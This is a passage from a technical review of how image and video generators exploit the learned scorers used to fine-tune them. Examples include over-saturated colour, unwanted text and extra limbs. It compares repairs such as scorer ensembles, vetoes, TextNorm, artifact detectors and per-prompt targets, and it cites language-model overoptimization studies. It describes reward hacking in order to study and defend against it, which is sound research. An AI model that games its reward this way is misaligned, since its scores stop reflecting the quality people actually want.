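The cause was the generator's objective, which set a target score of 0.9. The updated scorer could barely tell real from generated videos and gave both about 0.55, so the generator could never reach the target and training kept changing it to raise the score. CORE instead sets the target for each generated video to the score of a real video for the same prompt. On 44% of steps, the generated video already scores that high, and the score has no effect on the update. Flow-GRPO has no such stopping point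 because it turns even tiny differences in score into full-sized advantages.

Su and colleagues also give the scorer real videos that are bad. With $\ell$ as the raw score, its loss for a generated video $\hat x$, a good real one $x^+$ and a bad real one $x^-$ is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^+)}\big)+\tfrac12\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big).$$

Without the second term, the scorer could succeed by spotting any trace of the generator, even a harmless one. The second term makes it judge quality among real videos too, which have no such traces. CORE also continues ordinary training on real videos and pulls the generated videos' features towards those of matching real ones.

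CORE's main result may depend on the particular run. The paper's average over six measures rises from 81.38 for the untuned generator to 84.05 for CORE, but its appendix lists two complete runs at step 600 that average only 81.0 and 81.4. The study also relies on automatic measures. It is stronger evidence about how co-training can fail than about how much CORE improves quality.

Another approach is to give the scorer information about how far tuning has gone. Ma and colleagues built HPSv3++, a successor to HPSv3 that takes the stage of tuning and the generator's ability as extra inputs. When they kept the images fixed and raised only the stage from 0 to 1, scores within a group spread further apart. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, the standard deviation rose from 0.72 to 1.05. The stage therefore affects the scores, but to stop an exploit, the extra input would have to change which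 images score highest. A wider spread alone isn't enough, and Flow-GRPO cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation.

### More comparisons and more varied pictures

A scorer has to extrapolate less if its training data covers more kinds of image. Nguyen and colleagues found possible evidence of this in 2014, when their pattern search did worst on cats and dogs, which ImageNet covers in unusual detail. They also offered a second explanation, that with so many similar breeds it is hard to find an image that scores highly for just one.

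Ban and colleagues provide the best evidence for image generators. In the runs with checklists described earlier, the win rate rose from 53.7% to 64.2% as the Arena scorer's training data grew from about 10,000 pairs to 5.6 million. However, the scorers are checkpoints from a single training run with 1,024 pairs per update, so the 10,000-pair scorer had received only about ten updates. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of more training, and training longer on the same 10,000 pairs might have given a better scorer.

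The benefit also depends on the judge. With Gemini as the judge and the same checklists, the generator tuned on the full Arena scorer had a 64.2% win rate over the untuned generator, compared with 58.1% for the one tuned on PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, PickScore did better, at 61.1% to 56.1%, although it is a much smaller scorer trained on far fewer comparisons. Without the checklists, even the full Arena scorer produced almost no improvement, despite being trained on millions of votes.

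The content of the data may matter more than its size. For HPSv3++, Ma and colleagues collected 212,000 new annotations on images from frontier generators, rating aesthetics and fit to the prompt separately. With separate labels, researchers can see when an image has become more attractive by ignoring the prompt.

The Arena scorer's training also included augmentation. Ban and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and added pixel noise, to make the scorer less dependent on such details. The effect on colour is easy to estimate for a linear scorer if the two images in a pair get different random changes. Let $V_d$ be the natural variance of the difference in saturation within pairs, and $V_n$ the variance that augmentation adds to it. The scorer's learned response to saturation shrinks by the factor

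$$\frac{V_d}{V_d+V_n}.$$

Random colour changes as large as the natural differences between images would halve the scorer's response to colour. This would include cases where the response is right, for instance when a prompt asks for a coral reef and one image is grey. If both images in a pair were changed in the same way, the difference between them would remain and the scorer would still score colourful images higher.

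The main experiments don't isolate the effect of augmentation. The failures Ban and colleagues found after tuning were mostly unwanted text and photographic style rather than neon colour, which is consistent with augmentation having an effect. But their generator and tuning method also differ from those in the runs that became over-saturated.

### Choosing a repair for a particular exploit

| Exploit | Repairs that could reach it | Main obstacle |
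|---|---|---|
| Fine grain | Adversarial training, smoothing, RSA-FT | A long search may still find new patterns |
| Over-saturated colour | Labelled exploits, colour augmentation, reference images | The right amount depends on the prompt |
| Unwanted writing | Labelled exploits, reference images | Some prompts ask for text |
| Bare backgrounds under an object detector | Reference images | The detector's answer is already correct |
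| Extra limbs | Labelled pairs, reference images with sound anatomy | The scorer has to learn something new |

These are mostly inferences from how the repairs work, since no study has tried all four on the same generator and exploit. If shrinking and enlarging a picture removes most of its gain in score, the studio should begin with robustness to small changes. If the gain remains, as it would for neon grass, RSA-FT is unlikely to help much, and a few hundred labelled colour edits would be a better place to start. If the scorer is an object detector and the exploit is bare backgrounds, the studio has to add something else to the reward, because the detector needs no repair.

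## Combining several scorers

A studio can add scorers with different flaws instead of repairing the one it has. One network may give a neon meadow a very high score while another gives it an ordinary one, so a target that combines both scores should reward the image less. How much less depends on how the studio combines the scores and whether the scorers' errors differ.

### Mean, minimum, variance penalty and veto

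Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining $k$ scorers of language-model answers. The rules carry over to images unchanged:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2 .$$

Under the mean, an exploit that works on one scorer raises the combined score by $1/k$ of that scorer's increase. Under the minimum, it has to raise all $k$ scores. The third rule subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores from their mean. For two scorers whose scores differ by $g$, the minimum is $g/2$ below the mean, while the variance penalty is $\lambda g^2/4$. The variance rule therefore lowers the combined score less than the minimum does for gaps smaller than $2/\lambda$, and more for larger gaps.

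A veto uses a detector that gives only a yes or no. In the version that Ban and colleagues use, $v=1$ if the detector finds a known exploit, and the preference score $z$ becomes

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0).$$

They first normalize $z$ so that the average image in the batch scores 0. A flagged image can then get no more from the preference scorer than an average image does, and an unflagged image gets no bonus for passing.

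In the meadow example at $\beta=0.5$, a single flawed scorer turns 93.1% of the output into neon artifacts. We could add a second scorer that matches the first on ordinary meadows (0) and vivid ones (1) but gives the artifacts 0 instead of 5.

| Rule | Artifact's combined score | Artifact share | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer alone | 5 | 93.1% | −2.761 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 8.3% | 0.164 |
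| Minimum | 0 | 0.06% | 0.449 |
| Mean less variance, $\lambda=0.5$ | −0.625 | 0.02% | 0.451 |

If the second scorer also gives the artifacts 5, every rule returns 5 and the share stays at 93.1%.

The mean leaves many artifacts because the second scorer gives them 0, which only reduces the effect of the first scorer's mistake. If the second scorer gave them −3, as people did, their share under the mean would fall to about 0.4%.

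The minimum can be safe but useless. If the second scorer gives every picture 0, including the vivid meadows, the minimum is 0 everywhere and tuning changes nothing. The mean does harm in this case. It halves every score, which is the same as doubling $\beta$ to 1, so 11.2% of the output is artifacts and mean quality is −0.131.

A veto that catches every artifact gives the same result as the minimum in the table. But if the detector misses one artifact in ten, the missed ones keep their score of 5 and artifacts make up 57.4% of the output. Tuning multiplies the missed artifacts, so a detector that finds 90% of the artifacts in the untuned generator's pictures may still leave many in the tuned generator's output.

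All these rules need comparable scales. PickScore values are around 22 and ImageReward values around 1, so the minimum of the raw scores would always be ImageReward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that training on comparisons also leaves an arbitrary constant in each scorer's scores, different for every prompt, which makes a minimum or median across scorers meaningless. They remove this constant with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. A studio with scorers that are already trained can instead subtract each scorer's average for the prompt and divide by its typical spread. Scale matters most for the variance penalty, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the mean by ten and the penalty by a hundred.

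### Fooling three classifiers at once

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the mean confidence of three classifiers, CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. After only 4,000 generations, the mean was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its median over all classes was 65.2%.

An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, since the other two can't exceed 100%. So for those 231 classes, the images fooled all three. The median is weaker evidence that all three were fooled, because two completely fooled networks are enough for an average of 66.7%. CaffeNet and AlexNet also have nearly the same design, so the ensemble was less varied than it sounds.

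Images that fool several networks should also be more likely to fool others. A search against one network can use both that network's quirks and the features it shares with others. When the search instead maximizes the average score of several networks, a quirk of one network raises the average much less than a feature they all share.

A simple model gives a sense of the size. Let every network's score rise with slope $a$ along one shared direction and with slope $b$ along a private direction, with all these directions at right angles. If a search follows the gradient of the average of $k$ networks, then for each unit of distance the score of a network outside the ensemble rises by

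$$\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2/k}} .$$

With $b=3a$, this is $0.32a$ for one network, $0.50a$ for three and $0.71a$ for nine.

The 2014 transfer tests are consistent with classifiers sharing some features while having quirks of their own. When two copies of a digit classifier gave an evolved image the same label, the copy used in the search was more confident about 92% of the time. Independent runs for the digits 9, 6 and 2 also arrived at similar designs that fooled both copies. The exploits that still work against a studio's ensemble are therefore the ones most likely to work against a held-out scorer with similar training data, so checking images with that scorer becomes less informative as the ensemble grows.

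### TextNorm

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, combined ImageReward and PickScore after changing what each one measures. Their method, TextNorm, compares an image's score for the requested prompt $c$ with its scores for similar prompts $c_1,\dots,c_m$ that mean something else:

$$r^X(x,c) = \frac{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}+\sum_{j} e^{r(x,c_j)/\tau}} .$$

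The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the formula separates close scores. For "a photo of two dogs", the contrasting prompts could include "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". If the image scores about as well on those, the raw score evidently doesn't show whether the image meets the request, and the normalized score is low. Kim and colleagues then average the two normalized scores, and for some kinds of prompt they also subtract a variance penalty.

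They tested this on 27,500 images for 550 prompts. Three people labelled each image as matching its prompt or not. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a matching image scores above a non-matching one.

| Scorer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
| PickScore with random contrasting prompts | 0.641 |
| PickScore with contrasting prompts from a language model | 0.780 |
| The same, combined with ImageReward | 0.822 |

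Combining the scorers helped more than the contrasting prompts did, although the table has no row for the two scorers without those prompts. Kim and colleagues tuned the temperature and the variance penalty lightly on this benchmark, so the last figure is probably a little high.

They then tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and had three people judge 60 sets of images. With supervised training on the highest-scoring images, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on fit to the prompt, and image quality was comparable. With reinforcement learning, the gain in fit was larger but image quality fell. Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because the annotators whose labels guided TextNorm's settings had mainly considered fit.

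The formula suggests a further reason. Any part of a scorer's output that depends only on the image, such as a bonus for vivid colour, multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same factor, so it cancels. TextNorm therefore removes any incentive to make all pictures more colourful. It would also give a low score to the single noisy image that Freiberger and colleagues made to match ten unrelated captions. But a general preference for sharp, well-made pictures also cancels in both scorers. Neither then penalizes a loss of quality, and a stronger optimizer can reduce quality further.

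### ReNO's four scorers

Eyring and colleagues use ReNO to search for starting noise that improves a weighted sum of HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore. They compared this sum with each scorer alone on SD-Turbo, a one-step generator. The first three columns measure whether objects have the requested colour, shape and texture.

| Target | Colour | Shape | Texture | LAION aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
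| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

The combination has the best attribute scores and avoids the drop in aesthetic score that CLIPScore and ImageReward each cause when used alone. ImageReward alone gives most of the attribute gain, but the benchmark measures attributes with a question-answering model based on BLIP, which is also ImageReward's backbone, so part of its lead may come from that overlap.

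In a smaller test with 50 prompts per attribute, optimizing CLIPScore alone raised it from 0.362 to 0.483, while optimizing all four scorers together raised it only to 0.437. But the four-scorer images had the requested colours more often, 82.1% against 70.1%. A higher CLIPScore didn't mean better images, which is consistent with some of the extra score coming from exploits.

ReNO also limits the number of steps and penalizes unusual noise, so the lack of visible hacking can't be attributed to the ensemble alone. The ensemble is also less diverse than it looks, because three of its four scorers share a CLIP backbone.

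### Two verdicts from language models

Experiments on language models have tested ensembles more systematically, with more encouraging results in some studies than in others. Coste and colleagues trained five scorers from the same pretrained network on the same comparisons, varying only the random initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a much larger scorer stood in for people, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

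With best-of-$n$ selection from up to 12,500 answers, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed any overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, all the ensembles also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough for the minimum and the variance penalty, whereas a single scorer needed 0.2 and lost much of its performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that even three small output layers on one shared network reduced overoptimization, with little extra computing.

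Eisenstein and colleagues are more cautious. They pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 scorers per task. The scorers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But given the same 16 answers, two scorers from different pretraining runs gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. The scorers' rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning went on.

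Ensembles of separately pretrained scorers did better than ensembles that shared a pretrained network, and both did better than single scorers. Using the lowest score from any member did worse than the other rules for combining scores. None of the ensembles removed exploits that worked on all their members. For example, summaries became too short when the target was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

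The choice of judge probably explains much of the difference. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the large scorer defines quality. If it gives long answers higher scores, a smaller scorer that does the same is correct by definition. Most of the errors this setup can detect come from label noise, limited data and random seeds, and an ensemble can average these errors out. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and checked the outputs for recurring faults, so they could detect mistakes that all the scorers shared.

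If each of $k$ scorers has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have an error correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the mean's error is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big).$$

Five scorers cut the typical size of an error by 40% when $\rho=0.2$, but by only 8% when $\rho=0.8$. At $\rho=0.8$, adding more scorers could never cut it by more than 11%. Image preference scorers learn from people with similar tastes, so the higher correlation seems more realistic for a fault such as neon colour.

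### Adding a detector for artifacts

Experiments by Hong and colleagues show how much the choice of scorers matters when several are combined. They tuned Janus-Pro on HPS and Grounding DINO together, and in a separate run on the scorers used by an earlier method, T2I-R1, which adds ORM and a question-answering model to those two. They then repeated each run with their own detector, ArtifactReward, as an extra scorer. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on the WISE benchmark.

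| Target | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| The same + ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 (four scorers) | 0.495 | 0.568 | 0.593 | 0.673 |
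| The same + ArtifactReward | 0.558 | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.600 |

Adding Grounding DINO to HPS made training steadier and stopped realism from falling in the larger model. But the images were still over-saturated and still had bent rackets and extra limbs. Grounding DINO checks for objects, so a bright orange sky should not lower its score. In the paired artifact test, it usually gave the clean and the flawed image the same score.

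HPS with ArtifactReward produced higher realism than all four T2I-R1 scorers together, in both model sizes. Adding one scorer that responded to the fault improved realism more than adding three that mostly didn't. The additional T2I-R1 scorers did help images match the prompt. In the larger model, the T2I-R1 combination had a consistency rating of 0.466, against 0.426 for HPS with ArtifactReward.

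The large gain on the realism rating is not surprising, because ArtifactReward uses a vision-language model to check for unrealistic artifacts, which is close to what that rating measures. The gain also nearly vanished on a second benchmark, LLM4LLM, whose perception score covers clarity, authenticity and aesthetics. For the smaller model, ArtifactReward raised that score from 0.424 to 0.446 when added to HPS, but only from 0.448 to 0.449 when added to HPS and Grounding DINO. It also lowered the aesthetic rating in most of the WISE comparisons, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

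### Vetoes, gates and averaged weights

Ban and colleagues built the most elaborate current target, which sums three terms, each normalized over the batch. The first is a preference score from either the Arena scorer or PickScore. The second is a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt on whether the image contains the requested content. The third checks for additions that the prompt doesn't allow.

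They later added two detectors for exploits found in the first tuned model. One detects garbled text. The other checks whether the new image looks more like a photograph than the untuned generator's image for the same prompt. The comparison is useful because it is hard to tell from one picture whether a storybook illustration has become too photographic.

The table shows win rates against untuned FLUX.2-dev, in percent, for each choice.

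| Choice | Arena scorer, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena scorer, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions checked on every prompt | 60.5 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 49.9 |
| Additions checked on strict prompts only | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| Detectors as an added reward | 52.6 | 41.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Detectors as a veto, on every prompt | 55.9 | 57.0 | 50.0 | 55.2 |
| Detectors as a veto, where they apply | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
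| Average of two checkpoints from the veto run | 64.4 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| Average of models with and without detectors | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

All these runs used a single random seed. The confidence intervals, about 2.5 points either way, reflect variation from the choice of test prompts but not variation between repeated runs. A difference of two or three points could therefore be due to chance.

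The veto's advantage over the added reward is much larger, between 9 and 17 points, and appears with both scorers and both judges. An added reward gives the generator credit for passing the detector, whether or not the picture is good. If Ban and colleagues normalized this reward like the other terms, a failing image's score would also become more extreme as failures became rarer. With 1% of a batch failing, a failing image would score about 10 standard deviations below the average, so one false alarm could outweigh everything else. A veto can remove at most the positive part of the preference score.

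However, the veto run did no better overall than the run without detectors. According to Gemini, it scored 63.5% against 64.2% with the Arena scorer, and 57.1% against 58.1% with PickScore. With the Arena scorer, the model trained with detectors won more often on faithfulness and clean text, while the one trained without them did particularly well on composition and style. A studio that sells posters might prefer the first model.

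Gating means using a check only where it suits the prompt. A language model labelled 3,140 of about 10,000 training prompts as strict, for example "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". The target penalized unrequested additions only for these prompts. Applying the penalty to every prompt turned backgrounds plain white, which also happens when a generator is tuned on an object detector. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 400 prompts and agreed with the model about whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time. Gating the detectors made a large difference with the Arena scorer but almost none with PickScore when Gemini was the judge.

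Finally, Ban and colleagues combined two finished models instead of adding more scorers. They tuned the generator once with the detectors and once without, then averaged the resulting weight changes, $\Delta\theta_1$ and $\Delta\theta_2$, to get $\tfrac12\Delta\theta_1+\tfrac12\Delta\theta_2$. With the Arena scorer, the two models clearly lost to the untuned generator on 204 and 234 of the 1,000 prompts, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Because the models mostly failed on different prompts, averaging them could help. Averaging two checkpoints from one run did worse than averaging the two models in all four columns.

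User votes on the Arena site show a smaller gain from this last step. The untuned generator scored 1,133, the model trained without detectors 1,190, and the averaged model 1,202, give or take about 13 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining preference with the checklists. The detectors and the averaging together added 12 points, which is within the margin of error.

### Different ceilings for different prompts

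A combined target can also push the model too far on some prompts and not far enough on others. A good picture of fog may never reach the aesthetic score of a good picture of a reef. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores differed clearly between prompts. It argues that using a single target for all prompts causes reward hacking, because on some prompts the model can reach the target only by exploiting the scorers.

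The paper writes the usual loss as a constant $C$ minus the weighted scores. This loss causes problems because it keeps rewarding a higher score even after an image has reached the best score possible for its prompt without reward hacking. Changing the value of $C$ wouldn't help, since a constant has no effect on the gradient. Su and colleagues found the same problem in their video generator and used real videos to set a separate target for each prompt.

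Here the first targets come from the untuned generator, which makes 50 images per prompt. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto front. Training then moves the scores of dominated images towards the front using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is smallest.

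The untuned generator has reached these first target scores, but some of them can still come from exploits. A neon artifact with scores of 5 and 0 stays on the Pareto front because a vivid meadow with scores of 1 and 1 beats it on only one scorer. If artifacts make up 0.1% of the output, about 5% of the 50-image sets contain at least one.

The method also removes scorers during training. It starts with four: CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP. GPT-4o inspects the images at intervals, and when it finds early signs of collapse, the method drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Only ICT and HP remained. In an earlier test, they had predicted human choices correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 60% for CLIP and 73% for HPS. That test favours ICT and HP, however, because it included data from the project that produced them. Once only these two are left, the method takes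 new targets from the images it generates during training, so the targets can rise above anything the untuned generator reached.

In a study, ten annotators preferred the method's images to the untuned generator's 76% of the time, to images tuned on a weighted sum of all four scorers 80% of the time, and to images tuned on HP alone 61% of the time. This suggests that adding the weaker scorers to HP made the results worse, although the study didn't compare those two directly. The percentages may be based on only 93 judgments, despite the 300 prompts, because they all correspond to whole numbers out of 93. The margin of error would then be about 10 points.

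### Choosing the next scorer

Another scorer helps if its errors differ from those of the existing scorers on the images the generator will reach. Accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to whether they will. Eisenstein and colleagues' scorers looked interchangeable on ordinary data and diverged only on the outputs that optimization favoured.

The studio can test this with images it already has. It takes high-scoring pictures from an over-optimized run, keeps those that people judged worse than the untuned generator's pictures for the same prompts, and scores both groups with the candidate. If the candidate scores the bad pictures clearly lower, it can help under any of the rules. If it scores both groups about the same, it can help under the minimum, but under the mean it only dilutes the exploit. If it scores the bad pictures higher, it has the same flaw.

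In Wang and colleagues' run on HPSv2, all three held-out scorers gave the over-saturated pictures higher scores, so adding those scorers to the target would probably not have helped. A limit on average saturation, set for each prompt from the untuned generator's pictures, would have directly opposed the drift toward over-saturation.

This test covers only exploits already found. Adding a scorer that passes to the target changes which images score highest, and the generator may then produce images that fool both the old and new scorers. The studio therefore needs a short trial run with the new target, followed by another blind comparison. It should also keep at least one good scorer out of the target for that comparison.
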